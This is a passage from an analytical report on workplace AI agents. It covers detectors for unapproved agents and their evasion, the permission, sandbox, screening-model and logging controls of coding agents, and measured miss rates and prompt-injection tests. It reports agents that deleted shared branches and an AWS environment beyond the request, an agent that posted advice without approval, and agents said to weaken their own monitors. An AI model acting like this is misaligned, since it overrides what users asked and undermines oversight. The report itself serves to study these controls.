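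The detector missed three extra cases entirely. One agent ran for only five seconds and had stopped before the scan, one ran in a virtual machine, and one reached its model through an intermediary that the detector did not recognize. Canale and Soulis designed the detector for employees acting in good faith, and a person who sets out to hide an agent can evade a detector of this kind.

Timing limits detection even with those employees. Of 40 scans at random moments, 15 detected an agent that opened and closed its connection. If such an agent worked throughout an eight-hour day and the scans were independent, eight hourly scans would catch it at least once about 98% of the time. An agent used for a single hour would escape about six times in ten. The detector also identifies some AI services from a temporary record of recently visited addresses, which Windows keeps for five minutes at most.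 After that, the detector can't tell that an agent holding one long connection is using such a service, so an hourly scan will usually miss it.

The tested version of the detector lists 39 tools but not OpenClaw, so it would have to recognise OpenClaw by its connections and behaviour. The detector runs only on Windows, and early versions of OpenClaw ran on macOS or Linux.

### Notifying people instead of blocking

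When Agent Detector finds an unapproved tool, it opens a window that lists the agents on the computer, marks which are approved, and links to the employer's AI policy. The user must tick a box to close the window. The program logs the acknowledgement and shows the notice again after every scan until the agent is removed.

Canale and Soulis give three reasons for not blocking the agent. If an employer blocks it before knowing what people use, they may move to personal devices or web versions, where the employer can no longer see even part of what they do. Most employees mean no harm and may only need to learn that a policy and an approved tool exist. Employers that do want to block the agent already have software for it.

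The surveys described earlier give the second reason some support, since many employees did not know their company's rules on outside software or AI. A notice at the moment of use seems a sensible remedy, and it can name the approved agent. It is much less useful for someone who knows the rule and finds the approved agent inferior. The first reason is the familiar argument that bans lead people to hide their use. The detection test included no employees, so it provides no evidence on whether people hide their agents when blocked or stop using them when notified.

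Hourly notices may also annoy people into clicking without reading, or into moving the agent to a private computer, which the notices are meant to prevent. Together, the scans show when each person works with an agent, and employees who dislike being tracked could switch to a private computer just as those who dislike blocking could. Canale and Soulis accept that the right frequency needs testing, and note that French employers must inform staff, and in larger firms consult the works council, before they introduce such monitoring.

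They also built a silent mode that records what it finds without showing a notice. An employer could tell its staff about the monitoring, run silent mode for several weeks, and then turn on the notice in some departments only. Later, it could offer an approved agent to some departments with the notice and some without it. Comparing the groups would show whether unapproved agents disappeared from company laptops, and whether the notice or the approved agent removed them.

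## Approved coding agents and their built-in controls

Employers have adopted coding agents more widely than any other kind of agent. These programs read a company's source code, change it and run commands to test the result. In July 2026 Netskope found Claude Code in use at 75% of the organisations it monitored and Codex at 58%, both up from below 1% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of organisations using any AI coding app doubled from 42% to 84%. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using the tool.

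Netskope's percentages don't distinguish approved from unapproved use of the agents, so a single developer with a personal subscription may be enough to put a company in the 75%. Approved coding agents come with built-in controls, and the main question for the expected-harm formula is how far those controls lower r_in. The four main controls are asking the user for permission, isolating the agent, having a second model screen its actions, and keeping logs.

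### Asking the user

Claude Code's basic safeguard is to ask before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which a user told the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning abandoned lines of work on the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A request for approval gives the user a chance to notice the difference, if they read it.

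Users approve nearly all such requests. Anthropic first measured the approval rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too, and the rate alone is weak evidence of how closely people read them.

In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic measured attention more directly. It paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited by a research firm, to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

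The testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers protecting their own projects might catch more. But that doesn't explain why the testers' attention fell during the session. According to Anthropic, a developer may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so many developers would pass their fiftieth request in a workday.

Many users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. About half have written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python script, which in effect approves almost any command.

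According to other Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works for file edits, which a developer can reverse, but an interruption may come too late to save a deleted branch.

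Telemetry counts a session on a company account as approved use even when every check is switched off. An employer that looks only at accounts will therefore overestimate how much of its AI use is under control. Administrators can set a default mode for the whole organisation, which at least affects people who don't change their settings.

### Isolation

Isolation limits in advance which files and network addresses the agent can reach, so the agent needs to ask for permission less often. How much protection it gives depends on which parts of the agent it covers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent's own file tools and any MCP servers still run directly on the user's computer. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine confines those as well.

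Even full isolation leaves gaps. An agent with internet access can leak anything it can read, and one that can write to the project folder can damage the project. The provider still receives the prompts and the files the agent reads. Isolation might not have saved the branches, because an agent has to connect to the shared server to submit its work there, and the same login may let it delete them.

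Anthropic calls isolation safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the wider network breaks the isolation. A developer whose agent cannot download a software package has a reason to loosen the sandbox's limits or run the agent outside it.

### Screening by a second model

Anthropic's "auto mode" gives most approval decisions to another model. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead at once, as do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review and reverse later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the screening model.

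The screening model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks when in doubt. If it blocks, it reviews the action again with written reasoning and confirms or lifts the block. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to influence the check, and instructions that an attacker hides in a web page never reach the screening model. In the branches example, the model would compare the vague request with the irreversible deletion and block the deletion.

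Anthropic has published several measurements of how many dangerous actions get through.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by agents of Anthropic staff that went beyond the request | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Command shown to the paid testers | 1,053 showings | 11% |
| Attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation | Not given | 12%, then 7% after changes |

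The first row is the closest to ordinary work, but it covers only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the shared history. False alarms occurred in 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

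In Anthropic's experiment with testers, having a person approve the commands the model allowed would have added little. The model missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them, so their review would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but that advice depends on reviewers being more careful than the testers in its study.

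Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. Business customers who adopted auto mode also submitted about 25% more code changes. If both ratios applied to all work, total harm would fall by about half (2.4/6.3 × 1.25 ≈ 0.48). But people chose their own mode, and more careful people may have favored one over the other. The data also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their sessions for training, which may leave out many employers.

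In a separate test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with all checks off, so the models themselves resisted most attacks. Screening made a bigger difference for Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where it cut the attack success rate from 19% to 6%. OpenAI has since released a new version of its screening, which could change that result.

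Attackers publish malicious software packages under names that models tend to invent, so that an agent that gets a package name wrong installs the attacker's code. To reduce this risk, auto mode lets the agent install only packages that the project already lists, unless the user specifically requests another. It also blocks scheduled tasks that would keep running afterwards, which should slow the buildup of leftover automations described in the section on OpenClaw.

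Less annoying controls may be safer because people leave them on. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because its engineers had tired of approving requests and were starting to skip the checks altogether. Auto mode's screening model has since refused at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Anthropic does not report how many engineers stopped skipping the checks.

Auto mode has been the default for individual subscribers and small teams since August 2026. Large business customers initially had to turn it on themselves, and in late October Anthropic was still promising to notify their administrators before making it the default. For a time, then, developers had its screening by default on personal accounts but not necessarily on enterprise accounts.

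### Logs

A log's usefulness depends partly on how people sign in. *Claude Code deployment patterns and best practices with Amazon Bedrock* (2025), guidance from Amazon's cloud business, compares sign-in methods. An API key, a kind of password for programs, takes minutes to set up and never expires, but with one, usage records don't identify the user. Connecting the agent directly to the company's login system takes hours but identifies every user. An employer that chooses API keys to save time may therefore be unable to find out who gave an approved agent an instruction.

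A model provider's log also leaves out models that run on the developer's own machine. Netskope found Ollama, a free program for running such models, at 41% of organisations.

### Amazon's in-house agent and the one its engineers wanted

Amazon released its own coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. It had also invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, whose Claude Code competes with Kiro. In a November memo, Amazon's leaders steered engineers towards Kiro. Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that they would keep supporting the tools already in use but did not "plan to support additional third party, AI development tools". TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* reports that teams needed formal approval to use an outside tool for production code, the code that runs live products.

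In an internal forum discussion, about 1,500 Amazon staff supported making Claude Code an official tool, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*, which summarizes Business Insider's reporting. Some found it awkward that Amazon asked them to sell Claude Code to customers but didn't let them use it. Amazon's Kiro also runs on Anthropic's Claude models, so the engineers were asking for a different tool built around the same models. An employer can buy access to the best model and still not provide the tool that staff want.

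The thread shows demand for Claude Code, but not how many people were already using it without approval. Amazon does not appear to have published that figure. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said roughly 70% of its software engineers used Kiro, and its leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking progress closely. An engineer who opened Kiro once a week and used another tool for everything else would count towards the goal.

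Orosz (2026) reported in *The Pulse* that Amazon allowed both Claude Code and Codex in May 2026. Orosz calls the earlier policy a ban, which seems too strong, since teams could apply for approval and Amazon had promised to keep supporting existing tools. Still, about six months after the memo, Amazon had stopped trying to make its own product the main choice. The engineers had asked for the change on a forum their managers could read, which suggests that staff don't always respond to a restriction by hiding what they do.

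Amazon's targets also encouraged pointless use. By May the company was widely deploying MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents that connect to workplace software. Some employees said that colleagues gave it unnecessary tasks to increase their recorded AI use, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). This resembles the repeated queries at the Chinese medical-device company, but these agents could act on company systems.

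Amazon's engineering leaders later acknowledged the problem in a memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). They call measures such as token use and tool adoption "deeply flawed" and prefer to judge engineers by long-term results. They also say that heavy use has so far coincided with good results, so managers still have a reason to watch the numbers.

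The October memo puts results above the choice of tool but does not list approved software. The May reports remain the latest public account of which outside agents Amazon permits. It is unclear whether teams still need approval before using those agents on production code.

### The Kiro disruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a few weeks after Amazon's memo in favour of Kiro, part of AWS failed. In February 2026, the Financial Times blamed Kiro for the failure, citing four people familiar with it. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. GeekWire set out both accounts.

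| Point | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: an engineer's access rights were set wrongly |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to one system | One cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Second incident | AI tools had contributed to another disruption in recent months | It happened elsewhere in Amazon and did not affect AWS |

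The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Amazon's rebuttal neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon argues that wrong access rights could have caused the same trouble with any tool, or with none. This is true, but access rights are part of an approved platform. According to The Decoder, Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and an agent would normally share those permissions. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but might have hesitated first.

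PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action. If so, somebody either approved the deletion or had configured Kiro not to ask. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work without intervention, which suggests the second explanation. Anthropic's experiment suggests that a request for approval might not have prevented the deletion.

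TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* noted that AWS never published its internal report, so outsiders can't settle the question. They also can't tell from this case whether Kiro is more dangerous than Claude Code or an engineer working alone, because nobody has published how many similar changes went well. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems.

### When people act on an agent's advice

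These controls would have done little to prevent a failure at Meta in March 2026, because a person carried out the damaging step. Meta confirmed to Axios that an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw had posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, and the resulting change gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information. Meta said it had no evidence that staff had looked at the information.

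A request for approval might have kept the post off the forum, but only if the approver had spotted the error in the advice. Isolating the agent would not have helped much, since the agent did not change the access rights itself. A screening model that checks an agent's actions would not have covered the second employee's decision. A colleague's review of the access change would have been more likely to help, whoever had suggested the change.

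Amazon had a similar incident in early March, when its website and shopping app failed for some customers and more than 22,000 people reported problems. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing linked a series of incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other causes, and that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve such changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Amazon denied introducing the requirement.

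Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Access to company documents is one of the main attractions of an approved platform, because it lets an agent answer questions that a public chatbot can't. But it also makes old information seem more authoritative, since a person who found the wiki page directly might have noticed its date.

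### Data returned to the wrong person

Agents connected to company data can also show it to people who shouldn't see it. Suppose a sales manager asks an approved assistant why her region's costs rose, and it answers with individual salaries she didn't ask for, because someone had given it too much access to a finance database. Netskope counts such cases separately from uploads that break data rules, and reports weekly figures for its average customer.

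| | Mid-2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,498 | 4,731 |
| Uploads that broke policy | 44 | 69 |
| Returns of data the user or agent should not see | 12 | 31 |
| Such uploads per 1,000 prompts | 29 | 15 |
| Such returns per 1,000 prompts | 8.0 | 6.6 |

Wrongful returns grew faster than wrongful uploads, and at the busiest quarter of organisations they rose from 72 to 206 a week. Per prompt, however, wrongful returns fell by about 18% and wrongful uploads by half. Exposures therefore rose mainly because people and agents used AI much more. In the formula, N grew faster than r_in fell, though the per-prompt rates are rough because they divide one typical figure by another.

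Netskope attributes the rise in violations to connections to company data, particularly through MCP. In the ten weeks before its report, the number of people using MCP servers rose by 250% and the traffic by 375%. *Beyond Shadow AI* (Canzanese, 2026), a summary by the head of Netskope's research team, gives a slightly smaller, fourfold increase in traffic. Coding agents are among the programs that use these connections most. The explanation is plausible, but the MCP figures cover ten weeks and the violation figures cover a year, so they can't show how much of the rise came from MCP. The MCP figures also leave out servers that run on the user's own machine or inside the company's network, where much of the sensitive data probably is.

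Some of the 31 weekly cases Netskope counts are fairly harmless, such as an app returning source code when the employer had approved it only as a general chatbot. Salary data shown to a colleague usually stays inside the company, whereas an upload to an unapproved service goes to an outside provider, so Netskope rates the severity of wrongful returns as low to moderate, depending on the data. The risk is higher when the recipient is an agent that can also send email, because it can pass the data on.

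### Whether logged failures get corrected

The best argument for accepting such failures inside an approved platform is that the employer can find them and fix the cause. Amazon added peer review after the Kiro disruption and updated its guidance after the wiki incident. Anthropic built its tests partly from its own log of agents that had gone too far, and strengthened the screening model after Apollo Research found weaknesses. An employer can't learn this way from an agent on an employee's private laptop.

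But records are useful only if somebody reads them. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on having Claude do menial coding tasks, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. Spending is among the easiest things to monitor, because a bill can be compared with a budget. A wrong line of code doesn't come with a bill or a budget, and errors in approved spreadsheets lasted for years for much the same reason.

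People may also disagree about what the record means or prefer not to discuss it. Fortune (2026) reported that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document for Amazon's March meeting, and only the earlier one mentioned AI-assisted changes. Amazon may have removed the reference because it was wrong, as the company's public account implies, but engineers who read only the final version would not have known that anyone had suspected AI. Agents can also weaken the systems that monitor them, as OpenAI described its own agents doing in October 2026.

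Some failures of unapproved agents also leave traces. If an engineer had used a private copy of Claude Code to delete the AWS environment, Amazon's servers would still have recorded the deletion under her name, but not her instructions or the agent's reasons, so investigators might have blamed a typing mistake. An approved agent's log makes the cause easier to find. Amazon's remedy, having a colleague review changes to live systems, does not depend on approving the agent, because the reviewer can reject a change whichever tool produced it.
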